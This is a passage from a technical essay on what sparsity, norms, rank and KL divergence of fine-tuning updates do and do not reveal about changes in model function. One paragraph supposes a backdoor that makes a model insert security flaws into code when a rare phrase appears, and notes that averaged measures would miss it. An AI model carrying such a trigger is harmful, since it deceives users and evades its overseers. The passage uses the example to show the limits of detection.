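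In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of models that began with the same function in different coordinates, then averaged each pair's weights. For models trained from scratch with Adam on a text task, averaging raised the loss (the prediction error) by 0.052 nats, even after Singh rotated one model to match the other as closely as possible. Averaging copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2-small weights did not raise the loss. This is some indirect evidence that fine-tuning doesn't usually move models with the same starting point into incompatible coordinates, but it doesn't show what share of an ordinary update is drift with no function.

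For attention heads, we can avoid part of the problem by comparing the product W_O W_V in the two models. In the doubling example, the product hasn't changed, so its update is zero. But the sparsity of the product still depends on the axes of the residual stream.

### Rotating layers before RL

In the rotation experiment mentioned in the previous section, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. In layer 20, they rotated the space between the value and output matrices and reordered the attention heads. In layer 25, they applied only the rotation. Apart from rounding, both changes preserve the model's function. They then trained the altered model with RL and measured how many of the weights changed by training were in the same positions as in a run on the unaltered model. For comparison, they also ran RL a second time on the unaltered model.

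The overlap fell to about chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others. Zhu and colleagues take this as strong causal evidence for their second gate, in which the structure of the pretrained weights, or the model's geometry, steers RL updates. In their view, the rotation scrambled that structure, so the updates no longer went where they usually do.

A simpler explanation is that the rotation and reordering mainly changed which position in each altered matrix corresponds to which part of the computation. They left the matrix's singular values the same and carried its singular directions and sensitive directions into the new coordinates. The query and key matrices in layer 20 show this most clearly, because the only change to them was the reordering of heads. If RL strengthened a particular head in both runs, the changed weights would appear in different places in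 the two runs, so the overlap by position would fall even if training had done exactly the same thing.

The shape of the original pattern supports this reading. The changed weights formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output matrix. These rows and columns correspond to the heads' internal coordinates, which the experiment rotated or moved. The pattern was much weaker along the residual-stream axis.

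Rotation also affects training itself, because two parts of ordinary training act on each coordinate separately. One is bf16 rounding, which erases small updates to large weights. Rotation changes which weights are large, and therefore which updates are erased.

The other is Adam. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, so in units of the learning rate the step is (1, 1). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradients become 1.4 and 2.8, and Adam again moves both coordinates by one unit. In the original axes, that step is (1.4, 0), so only the first weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, would move in the direction (3, 1) either way.

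Singh measured this effect in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. Singh compared two copies of the model, one of which had its query and key matrices rotated together within each head, so both computed the same function at the start. Both were trained on the same data in the same order. With Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as when the only difference was a tiny perturbation of the weights. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent in relative Frobenius norm. With SGD, the copies did not diverge. Singh found the same contrast between optimizers in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains an added matrix of fixed low rank. So even a statistic that does not change when the trained weights are rotated may depend on the coordinates used during training.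 Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs has no such effect on Adam.

*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that SGD also gives highly sparse updates in RL, even sparser than Adam's, and partly attributes this to SGD's lack of adaptive learning rates. Adam's adaptive rates enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients, which would stay small under SGD. The number of weights that change therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the task, but Adam's dependence on coordinates doesn't mean that Adam causes the sparsity.

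The experiment by Zhu and colleagues rules out the possibility that RL tends to change certain positions whatever weights they hold, for instance because of the software or the architecture, since the overlap should then have survived. The positions depend on the pretrained weights as written, but the experiment can't separate a tendency to update along certain directions from the effects of relabelling, Adam and rounding. A better test would reverse the rotation before comparing the updates, ideally in float32. If the similarity between runs returned, the pretrained geometry would be the better explanation; otherwise Adam and rounding, which act on single coordinates, would be more likely.

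### Bases that do have a meaning

One objection is that some bases are privileged, meaning that something about the model or its training makes their axes special. If a weight connects two meaningful axes, whether it changed could be meaningful too.

The clearest example is the neuron axis of an MLP. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so it doesn't commute with rotation. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the values become (1.4, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We can reorder neurons, and sometimes scale them, but we can't generally mix them without changing the model's function.

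Some claims about whole neurons don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. If fine-tuning leaves every weight into and out of a neuron unchanged, that remains true after any rotation of the residual stream, because a row or column of zeros in the update remains zero. The number of untouched neurons is therefore a more robust statistic than the number of untouched weights, and so is the number of attention heads with no changed weights. But if fine-tuning changes only 10 per cent of the weights into a neuron, that percentage depends on the axes of the residual stream. The sparsity figures from Mukherjee and colleagues count single weights, so we can't tell from them how many whole neurons stayed the same.

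A neuron whose weights fine-tuning leaves unchanged may still behave differently, because changes in earlier layers can alter its inputs. A neuron also doesn't always correspond to one feature. Olah and colleagues, for example, described a neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars. So we can say that fine-tuning did not edit a particular neuron, but this doesn't show that the neuron still plays the same role.

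The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in theory, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that individual coordinates stand out in practice. They ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes, and tentatively attributed this to the way Adam rescales each coordinate. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that a version of Adam that rescales in rotated coordinates almost eliminated the unusually large activations.

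The choice of axes can also affect how well Adam trains a model. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated all the weights of a small GPT-2 model together, so that Adam worked in mixed coordinates. This made training 16 per cent slower. When they mixed only the weights leading into the same output neuron, training was no slower, and even slightly better. In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, those weights differ only in which coordinate of the stream they read. Adam therefore seems to benefit from keeping the weights of different neurons separate, but not from the particular axes of the stream. The usual axes are not the best ones either, since rotations aligned with the singular directions of the gradients sped up training. These models were trained from scratch, so the results may not carry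 over to fine-tuning.

Training thus makes the axes of the residual stream special, but the finished model's function doesn't depend on them, since QuaRot can rotate them away without changing the outputs. The axes may still help explain how an optimiser produced an update, or why fine-tuning changed the weights attached to an unusually large coordinate. But a coordinate that stands out isn't necessarily a feature. To show that fine-tuning did not change the connection between a feature and a neuron, we need to find the feature's direction and check whether the neuron responds to it as before. If that direction is spread over many coordinates, an update can alter the connection while leaving most of the neuron's input weights unchanged.

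## Why the size of an update says little about the change in function

The Frobenius and spectral norms depend less on the choice of coordinates than sparsity does, since they stay the same if we rotate both models. Even so, a small norm doesn't show that the model computes almost what it did before. The norm gives an upper limit on how far the output of a single matrix can move for a given input, but that limit becomes very weak for a whole network.

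### The limit for one layer

Suppose a layer turns an input vector x into Wx. After fine-tuning, the same input gives (W + ΔW)x, so the output moves by ΔWx. The spectral norm ‖ΔW‖₂ limits how far ΔW can stretch any input, so

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so we can use it in the same inequality, but the limit is then weaker.

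The output moves by the full amount that the norm of ΔW allows only if the input lies along the direction that ΔW stretches most. For example, the earlier update that multiplied three coordinates by 0.3, 0.4 and 0 moves the output by 0.4 for an input of length 1 along the second axis, but not at all for one along the third. In a wide layer, most inputs produce a shift far below the limit. If ΔW has rank one and the input points in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, the typical shift is about 1/64 of the limit. The norm also doesn't guarantee any minimum shift, so a large update may have no effect on the inputs that the model receives.

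A small spectral norm does limit how much an update can change the strongest parts of the original matrix W. Zhu and colleagues show this with two standard results. The first is that no singular value of W can change by more than ‖ΔW‖₂. The second is that the leading k singular directions, taken together, can rotate only by an angle whose sine is at most ‖ΔW‖₂ divided by the gap between the k-th singular value and the next. If the norm is 0.05, a gap of 0.5 keeps the rotation below 6 degrees, but a gap of 0.01 only limits the sine to 5, which is no restriction because a sine can't exceed 1. So an update can leave the leading directions almost intact and still reorganise the weaker ones.

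The limit gets looser with each added layer. If changes in an earlier layer shift the input of a second layer by δ, the output of the second layer moves by ΔW₂x + W₂δ + ΔW₂δ. In the middle term, the old weights pass on the earlier shift and may enlarge it. If each of ten further layers can double the length of a vector in its worst direction, the shift could grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In practice it will usually grow much less, because the worst directions of successive layers rarely line up and normalisation keeps the vectors from growing too long. But the limit has to allow for the worst case at every layer, so it permits almost any change in the final output, even for a small update.

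Generating text can magnify a small shift further. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their scores can determine which one the model generates, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

### Changes that add up and changes that cancel

Two updates with the same norm can change an output by very different amounts. For example, an output might be a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and an update might move each weight by 0.0001, some up and some down. If every change has the same sign as its input, the contributions add up and the output moves by 4,096 × 0.0001, or about 0.41. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √4,096 × 0.0001, or about 0.006.

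Training tends to produce weight changes whose effects on the output add up. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so a step of gradient descent on one example changes all the weights in ways that push that example's output in the same direction. The combined effect can be large compared with the original output. If the original weights have a size of 0.02 and random signs, the output is typically about 1.3. Changing each weight by half a per cent, so that the effects add up, shifts the output by almost a third of its typical size.

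This advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so a wider network can learn the same thing with a smaller relative change in its weights. In very wide networks, the weights can stay so close to their starting values that the output is almost a linear function of the changes, yet the network still fits its training data. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2019) named this "lazy training". If the network started from random weights with no ability at the task, everything it has learned is in an update that looks negligible by relative norm.

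Lazy training also offers some support for the idea of reuse, because the hidden features hardly change and the network learns mostly by recombining the features it started with. Whether fine-tuned language models behave like this seems to depend on the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues ran base and fine-tuned models on Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task, and measured how well fine-tuning preserved the pattern of similarities between paragraphs in the models' internal representations. A score of 1 means that the pattern did not change. RL models scored 0.94, while SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. In these experiments, nearly fixed features therefore plausibly describe RL but describe SFT poorly. Even a model that scores 0.94 could still have gained an individual new feature, since the measure compares the representations as a whole.

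### Why the same distance can have different effects

For a small change to all the weights of a model, there is a formula for how far the output probabilities move:

KL divergence ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

Here Δ is the list of weight changes, and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight and each pair of weights. The formula has no term proportional to Δ because the divergence is zero when the weights don't change and can't be negative.

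Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the score for the first word is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both inputs are 1, and the words start out equally likely. Two updates to the weights can have the same length, 0.14, but different effects on this choice. Raising both weights by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2 and the probability of the first word from 50 to 55 per cent, a KL divergence of about 0.005. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged, so the divergence is zero.

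The result also depends on the inputs. For an input of (1, −1), the second change would move the score by 0.2 and the first would not move it. The Fisher information for a set of texts is an average over those texts, so a direction that appears to have little effect on one set can have a large effect on another.

In real models, the least sensitive directions include function-preserving changes, such as scaling up a head's value matrix and scaling down its output matrix by the same factor. At the other extreme, Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that setting just one weight to zero could destroy a model's ability to generate text. Such an update has rank one and leaves billions of other weights unchanged. Later perturbation studies, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that a model's reasoning deteriorates sharply when researchers modify its principal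 weights, so high sensitivity isn't limited to a few isolated cases. These changes may be too large for the formula to be accurate, but they show that an update's effect can depend heavily on which weights it changes.

The formula also shows where the limit in Zhu and colleagues' first gate comes from. If a small training step moves the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, and F is at least some positive number μ in every direction the step uses, then

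½μ‖Δ‖² ≤ K, and therefore ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

With K = 0.005 and μ = 0.5, the step can be at most 0.14 long, as in the example where both weights rise. With μ = 0.0001, it can be up to 10 long. If the step includes any function-preserving direction, μ is zero and the limit disappears. Zhu and colleagues say that measuring these sensitivities directly takes too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning, so we don't know how tight the limit is in practice. The proof also covers only a single step, and many short steps in the same direction can add up to a long one.

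More importantly for the argument about reuse, the inequality shows only that a small change in the outputs implies a small change in the weights. The usual inference, from small weight changes to small output changes, requires an upper limit on F. If the greatest sensitivity is M, the divergence is at most about ½M‖Δ‖², which supports the inference only if M is not too large. The existence of super weights suggests that we can't assume this.

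### Random updates of the same size

Altaf tested whether the size of an update determines its effect, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with public base and instruct (post-trained) versions. Post-training had changed its attention and MLP matrices by 12.7 per cent of their original size. Altaf added random numbers to each of these matrices in the base model, scaled to have the same Frobenius norm as the real update to that matrix. The models then answered all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions.

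| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% |
| Base with a random update, first draw | 4.1% |
| Base with a random update, second draw | 4.8% |
| Base with the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% |
| Instruct (base with the real update) | 64.5% |
| Instruct with a random update | 11.9% |

The third random update is the most informative because it has the same singular values as the real update, and therefore the same Frobenius norm, spectral norm, rank and stable rank. The two updates differ only in their directions, but the real one produces a working assistant and the random one produces a model that gets almost everything wrong.

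Some of the damage comes from answers that run too long. Between 29 and 59 per cent of the answers from the randomly altered base models reached the length limit, compared with 5 per cent for the original base model. But among the answers that finished, only 7 to 8 per cent were right, compared with 63 per cent for the original model.

The comparison with the instruct model is harder to interpret, because that model answered in its own chat format while the base models saw eight worked examples in plain text. When Altaf applied the real update to the same matrices of the base model and used the plain-text format, accuracy was only 19.9 per cent. Most answers again hit the length limit, but 42 per cent of those that finished were right. The real update is therefore far less destructive than a random one in either format, though the size of the gap depends on the format. The test covers one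 model and one task.

The ranking reverses when the measure is perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which Altaf also computed. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well, and it rose from 18.1 for the base model to 33.1 with a random update and 50.1 for the instruct model. If we judged the change in function by this measure alone, we would conclude that the real update did more damage. So even when we measure function directly, we need to state the inputs and the task.

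Ordinary training can also produce updates of equal size with different effects. Altaf used DPO to train one copy of a small model on preferences from AI feedback, and another on the same data with half of the preferences reversed at random. Both updates had a Frobenius norm of 1.37. On new examples, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time and the second 51 per cent, which is about chance. Training on Wikipedia articles gave an update with a norm of 12.1, and training on the same articles with the words shuffled gave one with a norm of 12.3, although the shuffled text contained little to learn beyond which words are common. In these cases, the norm seems to depend more on how long and how fast the model trained than on what it learned.

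### Predicting what a model forgets

A weaker claim is that the size of an update predicts how much of its previous ability a model loses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a three-layer network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone, using RL and several versions of SFT, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

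They fitted a quadratic curve for each possible predictor and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence, from the base model to the fine-tuned one | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
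| Weight change weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Change in hidden activations (L1) | 0.52 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |

The norms partly predict forgetting, with an R² of 0.58. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting sometimes followed small weight changes and was sometimes absent after large ones. They report no score for rank, because every algorithm produced full-rank updates, and none for sparsity, because it disappeared when they trained in float32.

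The result for the Fisher-weighted change is surprising, because the formula above suggests it should do much better than a plain norm, especially as the researchers calculated the Fisher information on inputs from the old task. One possible reason is that the formula holds only for small changes, and many of these runs moved the weights too far. Measuring the KL divergence directly avoids that approximation. The scores for hidden activations are no better than the score for the spectral norm, so taking a measurement inside the network doesn't guarantee that it is informative.

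The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is less exact in larger models. In language models, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve with an R² of 0.71, and attributed the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a linear correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of accuracy on other tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the second relationship is clearly looser.

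Some of Chen and colleagues' results contradict the simple rule that a higher KL divergence means more forgetting. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT to follow instructions, the divergence was 61.1 and the model lost 26.2 percentage points on other tasks. Training the same model with RL on arithmetic puzzles gave a higher divergence, 70.6, but no loss. This may be partly because divergences on different tasks are on different scales, as the puzzles gave much higher values with every training method. But the rule can also fail within one task. When they trained the Llama model on general-knowledge questions, SFT on the model's own correct answers gave a lower divergence than SFT on a larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but caused more forgetting (34.6 against 28.9 points).

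Both groups agree that RL had smaller divergences and forgot less than SFT. This is reasonable evidence that RL often preserves old abilities, and it doesn't rely on weight statistics.

### Cosine similarity as a measure of size

As noted earlier, a high cosine similarity between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning mostly reflects the small relative size of the update. If the update is at right angles to the original weights and r times their size, the cosine is

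1/√(1 + r²), or roughly 1 − r²/2 when r is small.

Because the formula squares the relative size of the update, any small update gives a cosine close to 1. In the seven pairs of base and instruct models that Altaf measured, the updates ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 per cent of the size of the weights. If these updates were at right angles to the weights, the cosines would range only from 0.9999 to 0.992, and Altaf found cosines of at least 0.99 for every pair.

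A random update is almost exactly perpendicular to the original weights because there are so many of them. The random updates that ruined Qwen3-0.6B must therefore also have left a cosine similarity of about 0.992 between the original and updated weights, even though they were spread over every direction in each matrix. This undermines the inference by Tanwar and colleagues that high cosine similarity means fine-tuning altered only a small part of the representation space.

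Their own results show how little one can infer about function from the cosine. It was high in all three families of medical models they examined. They then removed each model's "tuning vectors", weight changes meant to capture the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights. Average accuracy on medical questions fell from 72.4 to 25.3 per cent in the Llama model, from 80.2 to 74.4 per cent in the Qwen model, and only from 79.3 to 78.9 per cent in the Phi model.

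Unlike the norm of the update, cosine similarity is also unaffected by uniform scaling of the weights. If fine-tuning multiplies a matrix by 2, the update is as large as the original weights, but the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned matrices is exactly 1.

The cosine is more useful for checking whether one model descends from another. The main public version of the OLMo 2 1B base model has a cosine of 0.00 with the released SFT model, and Altaf concluded that the two didn't start from the same random weights. The actual parent was a checkpoint from an earlier stage of training. Without this check, the difference between two unrelated models could easily be mistaken for a fine-tuning update.

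### From a change in outputs to a change in mechanism

Measuring the outputs directly would avoid most of these problems, but the size of a change in function doesn't show whether the mechanism behind it is new.

Fine-tuning can change a model's outputs greatly by strengthening an existing circuit. Suppose a circuit gives one of two words a score 2 higher than the other, so that the model chooses it 88 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning triples the circuit's output, the difference becomes 6 and the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. The forward KL divergence is about 0.35, roughly 70 times that of the earlier example, where the probability rose from 50 to 55 per cent. Yet the model still uses the same features, connections and procedure.

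A new circuit can also have almost no effect on average. For example, fine-tuning might teach a model to insert a security flaw into its code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one prompt in 100,000. Even if the divergence on those prompts is 10, they add only 0.0001 to the average over all prompts. A slight change in tone that adds 0.01 to the divergence on every prompt would raise the average 100 times as much. The Fisher information is also an average, so the weight changes that build the new circuit would appear to lie in insensitive directions.

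Testing more prompts helps only if some of them contain the phrase. Chen and colleagues estimated KL divergence from 100 examples for each task, which is sensible for measuring broad changes in behaviour, but a random sample of that size would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including the phrase.

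## What measured rank reports, and why rank measures disagree

An update's rank doesn't depend on its size, because doubling every entry leaves the rank the same. It was also the only statistic in the earlier table that stayed the same under every change of coordinates. These properties could make rank a better guide than sparsity or norm to how widely fine-tuning altered a matrix, but the exact rank of a real update is nearly always full. Researchers therefore use softer measures of rank, which can give almost opposite results for the same update.

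### Five measures of one spectrum

We can write any update as a sum of pieces that each have a rank of one:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and adds to the output along one direction, u, with a strength set by its singular value, σ. The directions u and v are the matrix's singular vectors, and the list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is its spectrum. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, or energy, so each direction has a share of the energy, p.

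The exact rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so adding slight random noise to a rank-one update makes it full-rank. Softer measures differ in how much weight they give to strong and weak directions. Suppose a 17 × 17 update has one singular value of 3 and sixteen of 1. The total energy is 9 + 16 = 25, so the strongest direction holds 36 per cent of it and the sixteen weaker directions together hold 64 per cent.

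| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values at least 1 per cent as large as the largest | 17 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ q ln q), where q is a singular value divided by the sum of them all | 16.0 |
| 90% energy rank | Smallest number of directions that together hold 90 per cent of the energy | 15 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σp² | 6.4 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁, the total energy divided by that of the strongest direction | 2.8 |

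If all 17 singular values were equal, the energy rank would be 16 and the other four measures would be 17. With one strong direction, the five measures range from 2.8 to 17. The effective rank stays high because it uses the singular values without squaring them, so the strongest direction counts for only 3/19, or 16 per cent. The participation ratio squares the energy shares, which gives the strongest direction much more influence. Stable rank depends only on that direction's share of the energy.

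The threshold is also arbitrary. If we counted only singular values at least half as large as the largest, the count would fall from 17 to 1.

### Updates of nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues reported that RL updates had nearly full rank, ranging from 99.2 per cent of the maximum for a Llama model trained with KTO to 99.8 per cent for a Tulu model trained with DPO. They concluded that these sparse updates, unlike a LoRA update, span almost the whole space available to each matrix.

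A sparse update can easily have high rank. If we fill a random 5 per cent of the entries in a 4096 × 4096 matrix with random numbers and leave the rest at zero, the matrix will almost certainly have full rank. So once we know that the changes are scattered across the matrix, a high rank adds little information about what they do.

Earlier work on SFT had also found high ranks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues measured how many directions it takes to capture 90 per cent of the energy in a full fine-tuning update. According to Altaf's summary, the number was 10 to 100 times the ranks that developers typically choose for LoRA.

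Rounding errors in the stored weights can inflate the count of directions by adding many weak ones. Altaf simulated bf16 rounding errors for several released models. In the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 1B, the threshold count was above 90 per cent of the maximum, but only 13 per cent of the directions in the DPO stage and 3 per cent in the RL stage were stronger than any that the simulated rounding produced. Rounding may also explain some of the near-full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues found in their bf16 models, but they don't state the tolerance below which they treated a singular value as zero, so this is hard to check.

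### Comparing an update with noise

A rank of 97 per cent sounds like a diffuse change, and a stable rank of 10 per cent sounds like a concentrated one. To interpret either number, we need to know its value for a matrix with no structure. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

mn/(√m + √n)².

The stable rank of a random square matrix is about a quarter of its maximum rank. So a random 896 × 896 matrix has a stable rank of about 224, even though it has no preferred directions.

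Altaf compared each measure with this kind of baseline, using the difference between two random initialisations of the same model as noise. Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M separately on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code and scrambled Wikipedia articles. For each model, the four runs used the same optimiser settings and nearly the same number of training tokens. Altaf also trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model further with DPO. The table gives the results for Qwen as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over all the attention and MLP matrices.

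| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions (SFT) | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Update from code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Update from scrambled text | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
| Update from DPO | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
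| Update from DPO, half the labels swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |

The SFT update's rank is only 2 per cent below that of noise by threshold count, but 78 per cent below by stable rank. Its strongest direction holds 4.2 per cent of the energy on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for noise, but the weaker directions still hold most of it. The update therefore has a few strong directions and a long tail, like the made-up spectrum above, and can correctly be called both nearly full-rank and concentrated.

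The baseline also changes how we should read the result from Biderman and colleagues. In a matrix with a maximum rank of 896, an energy rank of 0.541 means about 485 directions, or 30 times a LoRA rank of 16. A noise update would take about 640 directions, or 40 times that rank. Since an update with no structure would also have a rank many times that of LoRA, a large multiple isn't evidence that fine-tuning built many new mechanisms.

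But noise is a weak baseline, because the pretrained weights are also more concentrated than noise. The difference between the two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints from the previous section has a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, almost the same as the 0.080 for the real SFT update and far below the 0.336 for noise. So a low stable rank doesn't even show that one model came from the other.

### What the rank measures miss about the training data

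The training data can affect how concentrated an update is, but instruction tuning does not stand out from training on Wikipedia or code. If concentration reflected what instruction tuning teaches, training on other data should produce a different spectrum. In the Qwen model, the updates from instructions, Wikipedia and code have nearly identical values on all five measures. In SmolLM2, the stable rank varies with the data, from 0.020 for Wikipedia to 0.034 for code, and repeating the runs with different seeds changed these values very little. But the value for instructions, 0.025, lies between the two.

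The DPO comparison is more relevant to mechanisms because, as the previous section noted, only the model trained on the real labels learned to recognise preferred answers. Yet the stable ranks were almost the same, at 0.053 with real labels and 0.055 with half of them swapped. Altaf also compared the 16 strongest output directions of the two updates, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score at most about 0.04. The overlap was 0.27, close to the 0.28 between two DPO runs with real labels and different seeds. Neither the rank measures nor this comparison of directions detected the internal change that let the model trained on real labels recognise preferred answers.

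This experiment has limits. Half of the data had the same labels in both runs, and the model learned the preferences only modestly well. The 16 directions also give a coarse picture of an update, so a small but important change could lie outside them.

Scrambled text, which has little to teach a model, produced the most concentrated updates. The strongest direction held 9 per cent of the energy in Qwen and 21 per cent in SmolLM2. Training may have mainly pushed the output towards common words, but this doesn't explain why scrambled text stands out, because the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also lined up with word frequency in the later layers. Altaf leaves the result unexplained, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a concentrated update indicates a targeted change to an existing mechanism.

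The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the models trained for it have at most half a billion parameters. The general pattern also held in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, where the threshold count was 91 to 99 per cent of the maximum and the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. The controls with different data and swapped labels are more important evidence against inferring mechanisms from rank, but nobody has yet repeated them on models that large.

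### Effective rank and the dispute over superficial post-training

Some researchers measure the rank of the full weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, instead of the rank of the update. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this to test whether post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an instruct model, is superficial. Post-training would be superficial if a model gained nearly all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and post-training mainly taught it which format to answer in.

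They compared the entropy effective rank of matrices from seven pairs of Llama and Qwen3 models and found almost no difference. For instance, a key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the spaces that the singular vectors span, and that the model therefore keeps its pretrained knowledge.

This inference has a gap because effective rank depends only on the singular values, so it can stay the same even when the singular vectors change completely. If we multiplied one weight matrix by a random rotation and left the rest of the model alone, the matrix's effective rank would not change. But the layer's output would point in scrambled directions, and later layers couldn't use it properly.

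Altaf reproduced the measurement and added random updates of the same size for comparison. In Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed the effective rank by 0.13 per cent. A random update changed it by 0.50 per cent, and one with the real singular values but random directions by 0.48 per cent. These same random updates destroyed the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. In all seven pairs of base and instruct models compared, neither the real nor the random updates changed the effective rank by more than half a per cent.

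The real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones, so post-training isn't like adding noise. But this difference appears only in comparison with the random updates, and it doesn't show whether post-training added a mechanism. Altaf claims only that this measurement can't settle whether post-training is deep.

The two studies also disagree about a method for improving instruct models. Wu and colleagues compute the effective rank of the update, keep that many of its strongest directions, and weaken the rest. They report average gains of 0.4 to 1.7 points across five benchmarks. If the method works for the reason they give, effective rank would at least help separate the useful part of an update from the part that lowers the model's performance.

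Altaf found little support for this in Qwen3-0.6B. The cutoff was so high that the directions kept at full strength held 98.9 per cent of the update's energy. On GSM8K, the recommended version of the edit left accuracy at 62.3 per cent, while multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 raised it to 65.8 per cent. On this test, reducing the update's size helped more than choosing which directions to weaken.

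On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Wu and colleagues reported a gain of 5.1 points for the same model. Altaf measured gains of at most 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Shrinking the whole update seemed to reduce accuracy on this test, so shrinking isn't a general improvement either. The two studies used different prompts and answer lengths, and Altaf couldn't rule out a gain of one to three points. It's still uncertain whether the edit helps, but even a real benefit wouldn't show that post-training reuses old circuits.

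### Why RL may leave the spectrum nearly unchanged

Zhu and colleagues' finding that RL leaves the spectrum nearly unchanged needs the same caution. They compared models before and after RL in several settings. In one, other researchers had trained a 14-billion-parameter model separately with SFT and with RL, with similar results on mathematics. The singular values after RL were almost identical to those of the base model, while SFT changed them more. They also changed little in models trained with RL to use tools or follow human preferences.

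One of their measures is the length of the change in the list of singular values, divided by the length of the original list. A standard result, which they also use, limits this ratio:

‖σ(W′) − σ(W)‖ / ‖σ(W)‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖,

where the norms on the right are Frobenius norms. In OLMo 2 1B, the RL update was 0.3 per cent of the size of the weights and the SFT update was 9.8 per cent. If these percentages applied to a single matrix, RL could change its spectrum by at most 0.003 on this measure, whatever it taught the model, whereas SFT could change it by up to 0.098. A difference in update size could therefore produce much of the contrast that Zhu and colleagues observed, even between models with similar test scores.

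Their other main measure, the rotation of the leading singular directions, is more informative than effective rank because it depends on direction. But a small update can rotate well-separated directions only slightly. Random noise might rotate them even less than a real update of the same Frobenius norm, because noise spreads its energy more evenly and so has a smaller spectral norm. Zhu and colleagues compare RL with SFT rather than with random updates of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the stability is specific to RL.

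A useful control would be to compare RL with random updates of the same size. If RL rotated the leading directions less, that would support the claim that the pretrained weights steer RL away from those directions. It wouldn't rule out new mechanisms in the weaker directions, where Zhu and colleagues think RL makes most of its changes.

### Intruder dimensions

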